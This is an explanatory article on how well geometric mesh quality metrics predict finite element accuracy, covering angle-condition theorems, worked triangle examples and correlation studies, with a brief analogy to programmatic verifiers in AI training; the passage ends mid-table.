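# When checkable structural measures track expert judgment well enough to optimize

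## Meshes, quality metrics and programmatic verifiers

A structural proxy is a score that a program computes from a product's form and that people use instead of judging the product's quality. Software teams count the tests that code passes, and AI developers train models on similar scores. A proxy's criterion is what it should track, either a measurable outcome or an expert's opinion. In engineering simulation, an unusually well-documented case, researchers have argued since the early 1980s about whether the shapes of small geometric cells can predict how accurate a calculation will be.

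### Mesh, element and solver

Partial differential equations relate the rates at which a quantity such as temperature or pressure changes in space and time. They describe air flowing over a wing or heat spreading through an engine block, but nobody can write down the exact solution for shapes that complicated. To approximate it, engineers divide the engine block, or the air around the wing, into small cells called elements. Together the elements form a mesh, and the corners where they meet are called nodes. Flat meshes usually consist of triangles or quadrilaterals, and solid ones of tetrahedra (four triangular faces) or hexahedra (bricks, often distorted).

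A solver is the program that turns the equation into arithmetic on the mesh. The simplest version of the finite element method treats temperature as varying linearly across each triangle, so the values at the three corners determine it everywhere inside. The equation then becomes a large system of algebraic equations, roughly one per node, and the solver finds the values that satisfy them. The finite difference method replaces each derivative in the equation with a difference between values at neighbouring nodes. Both methods give answers that differ from the exact solution by an amount called the discretization error. Smaller elements usually reduce this error, but they add unknowns and make the solver take longer to run.

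The engineer has to settle on a mesh before the simulation can start, without knowing the answer. A bad mesh may crash the solver hours into a run or, worse, let it finish with a plausible wrong answer. Checking the mesh beforehand would save a good deal of trouble.

Klopfer (1982), in *Analysis of a Finite Difference Grid*, a contractor's report for NASA, described visual examination as the only way at the time to determine whether a grid was suitable. This might work for simple shapes, but for complex ones it was "an almost impossible task". Klopfer asked for criteria that a computer could evaluate, so that engineers could assess a complicated three-dimensional grid before starting a long flow calculation. The candidates included the volume and skewness of the cells, and how sharply their curvature varied.

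Klopfer went beyond such criteria and analysed the truncation error, which a solver introduces when it replaces derivatives with differences. This error depended on the numerical scheme and the solution as well as the grid. In one test, on a grid of 175 by 31 points around an aerofoil, the geometric measures showed where the grid itself would cause errors, near the trailing edge and at the outer boundary. Those errors were 2 or 3 percent. Larger errors, about 5 percent at the shock wave, came from the flow solution, which is available only after the solver has run. "The mesh cannot be judged by itself," Klopfer concluded, and recommended computing the truncation error afterwards and building a new mesh if it was too large.

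Industry adopted geometric criteria all the same.

### Four measures of shape

*Algebraic Mesh Quality Metrics* (Knupp, 2001) defines an element-quality metric as a single number that depends on the positions of an element's nodes and measures some geometric property of the element. It uses no information about the equation or the solver. *The Verdict Geometric Quality Library* (Stimpson and Ernst, 2007), the manual for a widely cited collection of metric code from Sandia National Laboratories, documents 13 such metrics for triangles and 23 for quadrilaterals.

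Three of the most common mesh quality metrics are easiest to see on a quadrilateral. The vectors X₁ and X₂ each join the midpoints of a pair of opposite sides.

**Aspect ratio** measures stretching. It is the length of the longer line divided by the length of the shorter:

AR = max( |X₁|/|X₂| , |X₂|/|X₁| )

A square has an aspect ratio of 1, and a rectangle ten times as long as it is wide has an aspect ratio of 10.

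**Skewness** measures how far the element leans. It is the absolute cosine of the angle θ between the same two lines:

skew = |X₁ · X₂| / (|X₁| |X₂|) = |cos θ|

Every rectangle has a skewness of 0, and a parallelogram's skewness approaches 1 as it leans towards a flat line. A hexahedron has three axes, one for each direction, and its skewness is the largest cosine of the three angles between them.

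**Scaled Jacobian** works corner by corner. Take the two edges u and v that meet at a corner, compute the signed area of the parallelogram they span, and divide by their lengths. The result is the sine of the corner's angle, and the metric is the smallest value over all the corners:

SJ = min over corners of (u × v) / (|u| |v|)

For a hexahedron, the signed volume spanned by three edges replaces the area, and Stimpson and Ernst add the element's centre to the list of points. SALOME's *Scaled Jacobian*, from the documentation of a simulation platform, describes 1 as a perfect element, 0 as an element with a collapsed side, and negative values as invalid elements. A negative value means some corner has turned inside out. Triangles and tetrahedra cannot have square corners throughout, so the Sandia library rescales their version to give the equilateral shape a 1.

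The formulas give these values for five quadrilaterals:

| Quadrilateral | Aspect ratio | Skewness | Scaled Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rectangle, 1 by 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Rhombus with 60° corners | 1 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Kite with corners (0, 0), (0.1, −1), (2, 0), (0.1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Dart with corners (0, 0), (−0.5, −1), (2, 0), (−0.5, 1) | 1 | 0 | −0.8 |

The kite is nearly a triangle and the dart is folded in on itself, yet both have the aspect ratio and skewness of a perfect square. Knupp noted that aspect ratio can be computed for any quadrilateral but is not meaningful for every shape. The scaled Jacobian detects distortion in the kite and the dart but none in the long rectangle. None of the three metrics depends on the element's size.

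The fourth metric is for triangles. It compares the area A with the lengths of the sides a, b and c:

Q = 4√3 · A / (a² + b² + c²)

The factor 4√3 makes the best possible score equal 1. An equilateral triangle with sides of 1 has an area of √3/4, so the numerator and denominator are both 3 and Q = 1. By Weitzenböck's inequality, every non-equilateral triangle scores lower. A right isosceles triangle with legs of 1 has an area of 1/2 and squared sides of 1, 1 and 2, which gives Q = 2√3/4, or about 0.87. Lengthening one leg to 2 lowers Q to 0.69, and lengthening it to 3 lowers Q to 0.52. Q approaches 0 as a triangle flattens, whether it becomes a needle with one tiny angle or a triangle with one very wide angle, and an engineer cannot tell from the score alone which of the two it is.

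In mesh quality, the same term can refer to different formulas, and the same quantity can have several names. ANSYS's *Mesh Quality*, a page from the 2009 guide to the flow solver Fluent, computes aspect ratio from the distances between a cell's centre and its faces and corners, so a cube scores 1.732. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Metrics for Hexahedral Elements*, part of the manual for the meshing program CUBIT, aspect ratio compares edge lengths at the centre of the element, and a cube scores 1. Stimpson and Ernst use another formula for quadrilaterals, which gives the 1 by 10 rectangle in the table a score of 5.5. Their library exists because two Sandia programs gave different results when analysing mesh quality. For triangles, the manual's "aspect Frobenius" and "condition" are both 1/Q, and its "shape" is Q. Pébay and Baker's *Analysis of triangle quality measures* (2003) proves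 that several common triangle measures have the extreme values people expect, and that some are equivalent, meaning that they share the same extremes and the same limiting behaviour.

### Metric, outcome and verdict

A quality score like Q, the accuracy of the simulation, and an engineer's approval of the mesh are separate things, though they are easy to confuse. Each depends on its own inputs.

The metric depends only on node positions. The outcome is the discretization error, the size of u − u_h, where u is the exact solution and u_h is the solver's answer on the mesh. This error depends on the equation, the numerical method and u itself as well as on the mesh. (In practice u is usually unknown, so researchers measure the error on test problems with known solutions, or against a solution on a much finer mesh.) The engineer's verdict is a decision about whether to use the mesh, and it depends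 on practical matters as well as expected accuracy. *Accuracy, Convergence, and Mesh Quality* (Chawner, 2012), a report on a workshop for mesh makers, solver developers and users, relays a list of these matters that includes the time allotted for meshing, the limits that computing resources put on mesh size, and the requirements of the particular solver. An engineer can reasonably reject the more accurate of two meshes because it will not fit in memory.

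The 2001 definition of a metric is purely geometric. Knupp (2007), in *A Short Course on Mesh Quality*, instead defines mesh quality by its consequences, as the characteristics that allow a simulation to run accurately, efficiently and with fidelity to the physics. Experiments have often found that geometric metrics fail to measure quality in this second sense.

In an example from the workshop, Christopher Roy of Virginia Tech solved the same equation on a mesh of perfect squares and on an adapted mesh whose cells varied widely in skewness and aspect ratio. The adapted mesh had much less discretization error. Someone judging by eye for regularity would probably have picked the squares, and the quadrilateral metrics above would probably have rated them better too. The metrics would then agree with that person's judgment but be wrong about which mesh gives less error. Conversely, an error estimate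 computed from the solver's output might rank the two meshes correctly but disagree with an engineer who has no time to build the adapted one. Evidence that a metric agrees with engineers is therefore not evidence that it predicts error, or vice versa.

### Verifiers, gates and targets

The same distinction between metric, outcome and verdict applies in AI development, where the metric usually comes from a programmatic verifier, a program that accepts, rejects or scores an AI system's output without human review. Unit tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A proof checker such as Lean checks that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules of its logic. Rule-based scorers check other properties, such as whether an answer matches a reference or whether the surface of a 3D model has holes. Developers use verifiers both to test models and to train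 them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training procedure adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards takes the scores from a programmatic verifier, while other versions use human ratings or a second model trained to predict those ratings. For a coding model, the metric is the share of tests passed, the outcome is whether the software works for its users, and the verdict is whether an experienced programmer would accept the code.

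How much the gaps between these matter depends on how people use the score. A gate rejects products below a threshold and gives no reward for scoring higher. In *PDETRIQ Triangle quality measure*, a short MATLAB function, Nordmark (1994) calls a triangle acceptable if Q is above 0.6. A right triangle with legs of 1 and 2 passes, one with legs of 1 and 3 fails, and an equilateral triangle gets no extra credit for its perfect score.

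The 0.6 is a convention. In the Sandia library the acceptable range for 1/Q stops at 1.3, which means Q must be at least 0.77, so the triangle that just passed Nordmark's rule would fail. The library's manual also lists Q itself, under the name "shape", as acceptable from 0.25 upwards. For the scaled Jacobian of a triangle, Stimpson and Ernst set the lower limit at 0.5, while Sandia National Laboratories' *Metrics for Triangular Elements*, from the CUBIT manual, sets it at 0.2. By the library's formula, those limits correspond to smallest angles of about 26 and 10 degrees. Knupp calls the choice of thresholds critical and says no theory exists for making it.

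Gates can still be useful, because gross defects are much easier to recognise than fine differences in merit. John Dannenhoffer of Syracuse University said at the workshop Chawner describes that engineers are much better at identifying a bad mesh than at judging a good one, and that "bad" often means only that some cell has negative volume. Knupp (2008), in *Remarks on mesh quality*, likewise accepts metrics that ignore the physical solution mainly for detecting defective meshes automatically, and considers them clearly inappropriate where quality depends heavily on that solution.

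A measure is used as a target when people search for products, or train a system to make products, that score as high as possible on it. In mesh optimization, for example, a program moves the nodes of a mesh until an objective function reaches its best value. The choice of function matters a great deal. Laplace smoothing, an old and popular method, in effect minimizes the sum of the squared edge lengths. Knupp points out that this sum measures neither shape nor volume, so the method is not always effective. For a triangle, the sum is the denominator of Q without the area in the numerator, so it can keep improving while an element collapses. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also uses its verifier as a target, but it adjusts a model's behaviour instead of node positions.

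A structural proxy used as a gate has to be accurate near its threshold, on roughly the kinds of product that people already make. If the proxy is the target of optimization, it has to stay accurate at the top of the scale, on products that the search has found and that no expert may ever have seen. It is still unclear when a proxy tracks its criterion well enough for each use, and how anyone could tell before relying on it.

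## What mathematics proves about element shape and error

The strongest justification for a structural proxy is a theorem that the error cannot exceed some amount if the score is good enough. Such theorems have existed for element shape since 1968. They give good reason to reject some meshes but little reason to prefer one acceptable mesh to another.

### From interpolation to the solver

Suppose we know the exact solution u, such as the temperature everywhere in a metal plate. The interpolant of u matches u at the nodes and varies linearly across each triangle. The difference between the two is the interpolation error, which we can work out one triangle at a time without running a solver.

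The solver has to pick a piecewise linear function without knowing u. For steady heat conduction and similar problems, a standard result called Céa's lemma guarantees that it picks well: its error is at most a constant C times that of any other continuous piecewise linear function on the same mesh. Since the interpolant is one of those functions,

solver error ≤ C × interpolation error

The error here is mainly the error in the gradient, averaged over the mesh, which matters in practice because engineers compute heat flux and stress from gradients. The inequality guarantees a small solver error when the interpolation error is small, but it does not imply that a large interpolation error leads to a large solver error.

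### The minimum and maximum angle conditions

*The maximum angle condition is not necessary for convergence of the finite element method* (Hannukainen, Korotov and Křížek, 2010) traces the first result to Miloš Zlámal in 1968. Zlámal considered a sequence of ever finer meshes and required every angle in them to be at least some fixed α₀ > 0. Under this minimum angle condition, the error is at most proportional to h, the longest edge in the mesh, so halving h halves the bound. The theorem does not establish how the error behaves on meshes that violate the condition.

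Many useful meshes do break it. If a temperature changes quickly across a thin layer and slowly along it, long thin triangles are an economical way to cover the layer, and they have small angles. Babuška and Aziz (1976), in *On the Angle Condition in the Finite Element Method*, showed that small angles are not the problem. They proved a bound of the form

error ≤ Γ(γ) · h · (size of u and its first and second derivatives)

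where γ is the largest angle in the mesh and Γ is a function that increases with γ but stays finite below 180 degrees. One angle of a triangle may be as small as anyone likes. Two may not, because the third would then approach 180 degrees. This maximum angle condition is weaker than Zlámal's and still sufficient. Two other groups found it independently at about the same time, and John Synge had proved the interpolation part in 1957.

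Babuška and Aziz called their condition "essential" and, "in some sense", necessary. To support this, they proved that on a square covered with rows of very flat triangles, the error cannot shrink in proportion to h if the triangles flatten fast enough. This example shows that large angles can do harm, but not that they always do.

### Two triangles that Q cannot tell apart

The harm is easy to see on a single triangle. Take f = x², whose true gradient is (2x, 0), and interpolate it linearly on triangle 1, with corners (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.01). The values of f at the corners are 1, 1 and 0. The only linear function with those values is

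L(x, y) = 1 − 100y

The interpolant's gradient is (0, −100). Since f does not change in the y direction, the gradient error is about 100 everywhere on the triangle. The error is this large because the top corner, where f is 0, is only 0.01 from the long side, where the interpolant is 1, so the interpolant has to fall from 1 to 0 over that distance.

Triangle 2 has corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.01), where f is 0, 1 and 0. Now the interpolant is

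L(x, y) = x

with gradient (1, 0). The error is |2x − 1|, which is never more than 1.

The quality score Q hardly distinguishes the two triangles. Triangle 1 has an area of 0.01 and squared sides that add up to about 6, so Q = 4√3 × 0.01 / 6, or about 0.012. Triangle 2 has an area of 0.005 and squared sides that add up to about 2, so Q is about 0.017. Both would fall far below any usual threshold, although one has a hundred times the gradient error of the other. The triangles differ in their largest angle, which is 178.9 degrees in triangle 1 and 90 degrees in triangle 2. Quiriny, Kučera and colleagues (2024), in *The tempered finite element method*, call the first kind of triangle a cap and the second a needle.

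The circumradius R, the radius of the circle through a triangle's three corners, does separate the two triangles. Oswald (2015), in *Divergence of FEM*, cites a bound in which the root-mean-square gradient error on a triangle is at most R times the root-mean-square size of the second derivatives. The second derivative of x² is 2, so the bound is 2R. Triangle 1 has R = 50 and triangle 2 has R = 0.5, which gives bounds of 100 and 1, almost exactly the errors found above. Gillette and Rand, in *What Is a Good Linear Finite Element... on a Generic Polytope?*, state that a large circumradius always means a large constant in the error bound for triangles, while a large aspect ratio need not.

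### Why large angles are sometimes harmless

Interpolation error on a cap can be arbitrarily large, but Hannukainen and colleagues showed with a short construction that the solver can still be accurate. The maximum angle condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. For decades, many numerical analysts had concluded that poor interpolation meant a poor solution, and some had stated that the condition was necessary too.

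Two families of meshes show that the maximum angle condition is not necessary for the solver's error to shrink. Both start from a square divided into rectangles of width 2⁻ᵏ and height 4⁻ᵏ, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. In the first family, each rectangle is cut along one diagonal, so every triangle is right-angled and the error shrinks in proportion to h. In the second, each rectangle is cut along both diagonals, so half the triangles are flat caps whose largest angle approaches 180 degrees as k grows. For a function like x², the interpolation error on those caps stops shrinking, because the interpolant has a false slope equal to the square of half the base, divided by the height, which is 1/2 for every k. The solver's error still shrinks, because every function that is piecewise linear on the first mesh is also piecewise linear on the second, so the extra diagonal only adds to the functions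 available to the solver.

The arrangement of the caps matters more than their number. Oswald analysed the mesh that Babuška and Aziz had used, in which rows of caps interlock like brickwork, and gave what seems to be the first formal proof that the finite element method can fail to converge on a standard problem with a smooth solution. On this mesh, the error goes to zero only if the squared base of the caps divided by their height also goes to zero. For caps with a base of 2⁻ᵏ and a height of 4⁻ᵏ/2, that ratio stays at 2, so the method does not converge. The second family of Hannukainen and colleagues contains the same caps, so its worst element has the same size, angles and Q, yet the method converges there. Oswald also found that adding vertical lines to the brickwork restores convergence, even though many of the caps remain.

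Quiriny, Kučera and colleagues explain the difference with linear algebra. The solver minimizes an energy that depends on the gradient. On a very flat cap this energy is enormous unless the value at the middle corner lies on the straight line between the values at the other two, so the solver puts it there. In a single cap this constraint is harmless because it amounts to interpolating along an edge. In a long band of caps the constraints link together and force the computed solution to be nearly linear along the whole band, even if the true solution is not. A needle only forces the two ends of its short side to have nearly equal values, so even a band of needles is harmless.

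Mathematicians have not yet found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for finite element convergence on general meshes. In *On necessary and sufficient conditions for finite element convergence*, Kučera (2016) derived the first non-trivial necessary condition, which limits how long a band of degenerating caps can be. In *Optimal convergence results for finite elements on extremely deformed meshes*, Kučera (2024) settled the case of a band of caps and described the result as only the second optimal analysis of any mesh that violates the maximum angle condition. Much less is known in three dimensions, even about interpolation.

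Large angles still can't be safely ignored. Hannukainen and colleagues also refined a mesh of tetrahedra in two ways, one of which produces large angles between faces. The error fell roughly as N^(−1/10) with that method and as N^(−1/3) with the other, where N is the number of unknowns. At those rates, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many unknowns with the method that produces large angles, compared with 8 times as many with the other.

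The conditions on element shape also depend on the solver. *Convergent finite elements on arbitrary meshes, the WG method* (2024) proves that the weak Galerkin method, a variant of the finite element method, converges on triangular and tetrahedral meshes with no angle condition.

### The best shape depends on the solution

Triangles 1 and 2 both have their long side along the x axis, the direction in which f = x² curves. Rotating each triangle by 90 degrees leaves its angles and score the same but changes the error for f, as the calculations below show. The last row is for an equilateral triangle with the same area as the needle.

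| Triangle | Largest angle | Q | R | Largest gradient error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap, long side along x (triangle 1) | 178.9° | 0.012 | 50 | 100 |
| Needle, long side along x (triangle 2) | 90° | 0.017 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cap, long side along y | 178.9° | 0.012 | 50 | 0.01 |
| Needle, long side along y | 90° | 0.017 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Equilateral, one side along x | 60° | 1 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The turned cap is as accurate as the turned needle, and both beat the equilateral triangle by a factor of eleven. With its long side along y, the cap extends only 0.01 in the x direction, so f barely changes across it. Mirebeau (2018), in *Optimal meshes for finite elements of arbitrary order*, proves that for x² there is no best triangle of a given area, at least when the error is measured in the values of f. The error keeps falling as the triangle gets longer in the y direction. Q also falls towards zero,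 so for this function it gives more accurate triangles worse scores.

Most functions bend in every direction, but by different amounts. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the curvatures of a function f in the directions where it bends most and least (the eigenvalues of its matrix of second derivatives). The best triangle for approximating the values of f is an equilateral one squeezed by √λ₁ in the first direction and √λ₂ in the second. *New metric tensors for anisotropic mesh generation* (2011) credits this result to D'Azevedo and Simpson. Rescaling the coordinates by these factors makes f bend equally in all directions, so no direction needs special treatment.

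The best triangle for the gradient is even longer than the best one for the values. Cao (2005), in *On the Error of Linear Interpolation and the Orientation, Aspect Ratio*, derived exact formulas for the errors in both when f is quadratic. The optimal aspect ratio is √|λ₁/λ₂| for the values and about 0.8 |λ₁/λ₂| for the gradient. For the gradient, the triangle should also be acute, isosceles and aligned with the function. If f bends 100 times as much in one direction as in the other, the two optimal ratios are 10 and 80. An equilateral triangle stretched by a factor r has Q = 2r/(1 + r²), so triangles of roughly these shapes score 0.20 and 0.025, both below Nordmark's cut-off of 0.6.

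Cao's formulas also show when caps are safe. A mesh aligned with the function's direction doesn't need to meet the maximum angle condition if the aspect ratios of its triangles are at most about √|λ₁/λ₂|. For x², λ₂ is zero, so the limit is infinite and the turned cap in the table does no harm.

Jonathan Shewchuk's 2002 paper *What Is a Good Linear Finite Element?* separates small interpolation error from good conditioning, two aims that a single score tends to merge. *Adaptive Surface Meshes from Harmonic Maps* (2023) reports that Shewchuk found an aspect ratio of |λ₁/λ₂| can be optimal for the gradient part of the interpolation error, which is close to Cao's figure. Conditioning concerns the system of equations the solver works on. In a badly conditioned system, rounding errors grow and iterative methods take many more steps. Small angles make conditioning worse even where they don't affect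 accuracy, which is a reason for quality metrics to penalize even accurate needles.

Q turns out to measure conditioning rather well. For steady heat conduction each triangle adds a 3 by 3 matrix to the system. Its diagonal entries are a²/4A, b²/4A and c²/4A, where a, b and c are the sides and A is the area. One of the matrix's three eigenvalues is always zero, so the other two add up to

(a² + b² + c²) / 4A = √3 / Q

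An equilateral triangle has two eigenvalues of 0.87. The largest eigenvalue is about 150 for triangle 1 and about 100 for triangle 2. The cap and the needle are about equally bad on this measure, so Q correctly gives them similar scores. Q is misleading only when someone uses it to measure accuracy. Most equation solvers work well with a few large eigenvalues, so a handful of needles is seldom a serious problem.

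### Putting the solution into the metric

Huang (2005), in *Measuring Mesh Qualities and Application to Variational Mesh Adaptation*, built the solution into the measure of quality. Huang gives each element three numbers. The geometric measure describes shape alone, and for triangles it is the same as 1/Q. The alignment measure is 1 when the element is stretched to match the solution's curvature, and grows with the mismatch. The adaptation measure compares the element's size with how fast the solution is changing there, and is large for an element that is too big for its place. In the bound on the gradient error of linear interpolation in two dimensions, each element contributes the product

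√(geometric) × alignment × √(adaptation)

Because the three factors multiply, a good value of one can make up for a bad value of another. A poorly shaped element can still have a small error bound if it is small or aligned with the solution. The geometric measure does not appear in the corresponding bound for the error in values.

Huang's analytical example is a function on the unit square that changes steeply within a distance of about ε from two of the sides. He compares a uniform grid with a mesh that has the same number of elements but packs half of its grid lines in each direction into the steep layers, leaving long thin elements beside the two sides. As ε shrinks, the geometric measure of those elements grows like 1/(ε|ln ε|), while the error bound shrinks to about ε√|ln ε| times the uniform grid's bound. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constant factors, the geometric measure is about 145 times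 worse than the uniform grid's, even though the error bound is about 380 times smaller.

Huang's measure requires the solution's derivatives, which are usually what the simulation is run to find. Huang estimates them from a computed solution and reports that this works well in tests. But the measure then can't be checked before the solver runs, which is also true of Klopfer's truncation error. Huang's product is also still an upper bound. It is loose in places because it avoids angle conditions, and so it penalizes the shapes of caps and needles alike.

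### A gate but not a ranking

A sufficient condition suits a gate, which only has to guarantee something about the meshes it accepts, and Nordmark's rule does this. Trigonometry shows that a triangle with Q of at least 0.6 has no angle below about 22 degrees and none above 120. A sequence of meshes that passes the rule therefore satisfies both Zlámal's condition and that of Babuška and Aziz, so the solver's error shrinks at least in proportion to h. A cut-off of 0.3 would also keep the angles away from 0 and 180 degrees and give the same rate of convergence, but with a larger constant. The theorems therefore support using a fixed threshold but do not determine its value, which is the gap Knupp pointed out.

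Some popular metrics have even less mathematical support. Engvall and Evans (2018), in *Mesh Quality Metrics for Isogeometric Bernstein-Bézier Discretizations*, studied curved elements. The usual metric for these is also called the scaled Jacobian, but it differs from the corner-based one and equals 1 on any mesh of straight-sided triangles, including caps. They built sequences of meshes on which this score stayed above a fixed positive level but the error still shrank more slowly than it should, so requiring a minimum score guarantees very little about accuracy.

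A pass/fail check based on a theorem still rejects meshes that would have worked, and meeting it can take considerable time. *Taming Slivers* (Quiriny, Lambrechts and colleagues, 2026) discusses slivers, which are nearly flat tetrahedra whose edges are all of normal length. Mesh generators can quickly remove more than 90 percent of them, but removing all of them typically takes far longer than making the mesh and may not succeed. Isolated slivers, like isolated caps, only tie a few values together, so it makes little sense to reject a mesh of several million elements because it contains a few dozen slivers.

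A sufficient condition for low error is not enough to rank meshes. Mesh A can have a smaller upper bound on its error than mesh B and still have the larger error, because each error can lie anywhere below its bound. In the table, the equilateral triangle has the best Q and R of the five triangles, and the cap with its long side along y is among the worst on both, but the cap is eleven times more accurate. No metric based only on shape can rank triangles correctly for every solution, because rotating a triangle leaves its shape unchanged but can change its error by a factor of 10,000.

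Among all triangles of a given area, the equilateral one has the smallest circumradius, and so the lowest upper bound on gradient error when the direction in which the solution bends is unknown. It is also the best shape when the solution bends equally in all directions. Raising Q is sensible in both cases. In a boundary layer or at a shock wave, where the solution has a strong direction, raising Q may sacrifice most of the accuracy. How often a higher score goes with a smaller error therefore has to be measured rather than proved, because it depends on which problems engineers actually solve.

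## Experiments correlating mesh quality with solver accuracy

To find out how well a quality score predicts error, researchers make many meshes of the same object, solve the same problem on each, and compare the scores with the errors. Most of them summarise the comparison with Pearson's correlation coefficient:

r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² )

Here xᵢ is the score of mesh i, yᵢ is its error, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the meshes. The correlation r is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear trend. The square of r is the share of the variation in error that a straight line accounts for, so when r is 0.7 or −0.7, the line accounts for about half.

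Published results range from nearly perfect correlation to none. Some of the disagreement comes from differences between solvers and equations, but much of it comes from how researchers chose their meshes.

### Randomly perturbed hexahedral meshes

Developers of hexahedral meshing methods usually report the minimum scaled Jacobian, the score of the worst element in the mesh. It has to be positive, but whether raising it further helps is less clear. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Hex-mesh Quality Metrics via Correlation Analysis*, compared it with the other hexahedron metrics in the Sandia library, 19 in all. They computed nearly all of these both for the worst element and as an average over the mesh, which gave 38 numbers per mesh.

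The researchers made their own meshes because those from existing software were too alike for this purpose. For each of 22 objects, they started with one good mesh and moved its interior nodes by small random amounts. The first round damaged only a few elements, which spread out the worst-element scores but left the averages almost unchanged. The second round spread out the averages as well. After removing outliers, they had several hundred meshes per object (between 525 and 735 for six of the objects). Each object's meshes had the same number of elements, the same connections between nodes and the same total volume, and none contained an inverted element.

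They then set up three problems on each mesh: linear elasticity (small deformations of a solid), Poisson's equation (which covers steady heat conduction) and Stokes flow (very slow viscous flow). The exact solutions were unknown, so they judged accuracy by an eigenvalue. A vibrating string shows the principle. For a string of length 1 with fixed ends, the smallest eigenvalue, which sets the lowest note, is π², or about 9.87. If we divide the string into two linear elements that meet at position p, the computed value is

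λ = 3 / ( p(1 − p) )

The computed eigenvalue is 12 with the node in the middle and 14.3 with the node at 0.3. The computed string is always too stiff because it can bend only at the node, and an uneven division makes it stiffer still. Gao and colleagues did much the same in three dimensions, taking the smallest non-zero eigenvalue on each perturbed mesh and subtracting the value computed on a dense mesh of the same object, with about 100,000 elements. For stability they used the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, which is high when the system of equations is badly conditioned.

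The averages correlated more strongly than the worst-element values with both accuracy and stability. Among the worst-element values, maximum skewness ranked highest for most problems, and the minimum scaled Jacobian ranked much lower. For Poisson's equation and Stokes flow, the metrics correlated much more strongly with stability than with accuracy, and Gao and colleagues concluded that poor average quality slows the solver on these equations but has little effect on its accuracy. For elasticity, the averages correlated strongly with both. The correlation with stability is consistent with the mathematics, since Q and related metrics largely measure conditioning.

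The scaled Jacobian did badly only in its popular form, the minimum over all elements. In a further test, Gao and colleagues chose a known solution to Poisson's equation, cos x + yz + exp(x + z), and measured the error directly. The average scaled Jacobian was among the four measures that correlated most strongly with it. The minimum depends on one element out of thousands, and the random perturbation had moved nodes all over the mesh, so it is not surprising that the minimum was a poor guide to the overall error. Gao and colleagues also admit that their worst elements may not have been bad enough to do much harm. They had discarded inverted meshes, which are the cases the minimum scaled Jacobian is best at detecting, so its low ranking is not a reason to avoid using it as a gate.

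Their main warning is that artificially perturbed meshes may not behave like the ones engineers use. Random perturbation never produces a mesh whose elements are long and thin to suit the solution, like the adapted mesh that Christopher Roy showed at the 2011 workshop. The experiment therefore shows that random damage to a good mesh makes the simulation worse, but not whether a more regular mesh is better than one fitted to the solution. Random damage also worsens every average at once. All the averages ended up in a single statistical cluster, and their rankings barely differed, so the data can't show which geometric property causes the harm.

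Gao and colleagues add that their eigenvalue and root-mean-square measures of error may not be the ones that matter in practice, where engineers often need accurate gradients. *Hex-Mesh Generation and Processing* (2022), a survey that cites this experiment, says it is still unclear in detail how the metrics affect accuracy.

### Opposite findings at one workshop

John Dannenhoffer had already presented a large benchmark study of flow simulation at the 2011 workshop in Dayton, Ohio. It simulated air flowing at Mach 2, without viscosity, past a double-wedge aerofoil (a thin diamond shape) with 5-degree wedges, tilted 3 degrees to the flow. Dannenhoffer varied the grid's resolution, aspect ratio, clustering, skew, taper and "wiggle", and according to Chawner found little if any correlation between the grid metrics and the accuracy of the solution.

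Dannenhoffer had trouble changing one metric without changing another. For example, adding wiggle to the grid lines also made the cells more skewed. When metrics change together, the effect of one can easily be hidden. Clustering grid lines around a shock wave raises the aspect ratio of the cells there but reduces the error, so a study that varies clustering and aspect ratio together may find that aspect ratio makes no difference.

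The choice of flow may also help explain the weak correlation, as Chawner notes. In supersonic flow without viscosity, the air moves almost uniformly between the shocks and expansion waves that start at the wedge's corners, so cell shape hardly affects the answer in those regions. Most of the error probably arose at the shocks and depended on the grid there, while the metrics described cells throughout the grid. Fattah, Angland and Zhang (2016), in *A priori grid quality estimation for high-order finite differencing*, suggest another reason for weak correlations in studies like this one. Many solvers add artificial damping or filtering to remain stable, which can mask the effect of a poor grid and blur fine detail in the flow.

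At the same workshop, David McDaniel of the University of Alabama at Birmingham showed that mesh quality correlated with accuracy in the flow solver Kestrel. He used metrics that Kestrel's developers had chosen for it. One measures how well cells line up with the nearest solid surface, and another concerns how the solver estimates gradients from neighbouring cells. McDaniel said that the mixed-element meshes Kestrel mostly uses are terrible by traditional metrics, though they are known to give accurate results.

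The two findings are compatible because Dannenhoffer tested general-purpose geometric metrics on one supersonic flow, while McDaniel tested tailored metrics on a different solver. Chawner gives no correlation coefficient for either study and recommends repeating Dannenhoffer's study with other solvers and flow conditions.

### Changing one distortion at a time

Researchers can isolate the effect of one defect by building meshes that have no others. In *A priori mesh quality metric error analysis*, Lowrie, Lukin and Shumlak (2011) covered a square with identical distorted elements and increased one distortion at a time. They stretched the elements, sheared them, opened one angle towards 180 degrees, or shrank one edge towards zero. In another distortion, which they called skew, rectangular elements alternated with leaning ones, so the grid lines zigzagged. For the comparison with metrics,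 they fixed the resolution at 256 by 256 elements and used fourth-degree polynomials inside each element instead of linear functions. The test problems, all with known solutions, were Poisson's equation, the advection equation (which carries a quantity along with a flow) and a linearized model of a magnetized fluid.

They did not use Pearson's coefficient. They rescaled both the metric and the inverse of the error to run from 1 for an undistorted element to 0 for a degenerate one, and measured the gap between the two curves with a chi-squared statistic:

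χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ

Here Oᵢ is the rescaled inverse error and Eᵢ is the metric. A perfect match gives 0. An error that did not respond to the distortion would give about 0.5, and Lowrie and colleagues counted anything below 0.25 as a meaningful fit. This test is stricter than correlation, because when a single setting makes the mesh steadily worse, almost any sensible metric falls and almost any error rises, so the correlation is high.

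The two most consistent metrics were a product of Knupp's size and skew measures, which looks at one element at a time, and the condition number of the whole system of equations. These are some of their chi-squared values, where lower is better:

| Equation | Distortion | Error measured | Knupp's product | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | Stretch | Root mean square | 0.0014 | 0.12 |
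| Poisson | Skew | Root mean square | 0.095 | 0.0002 |
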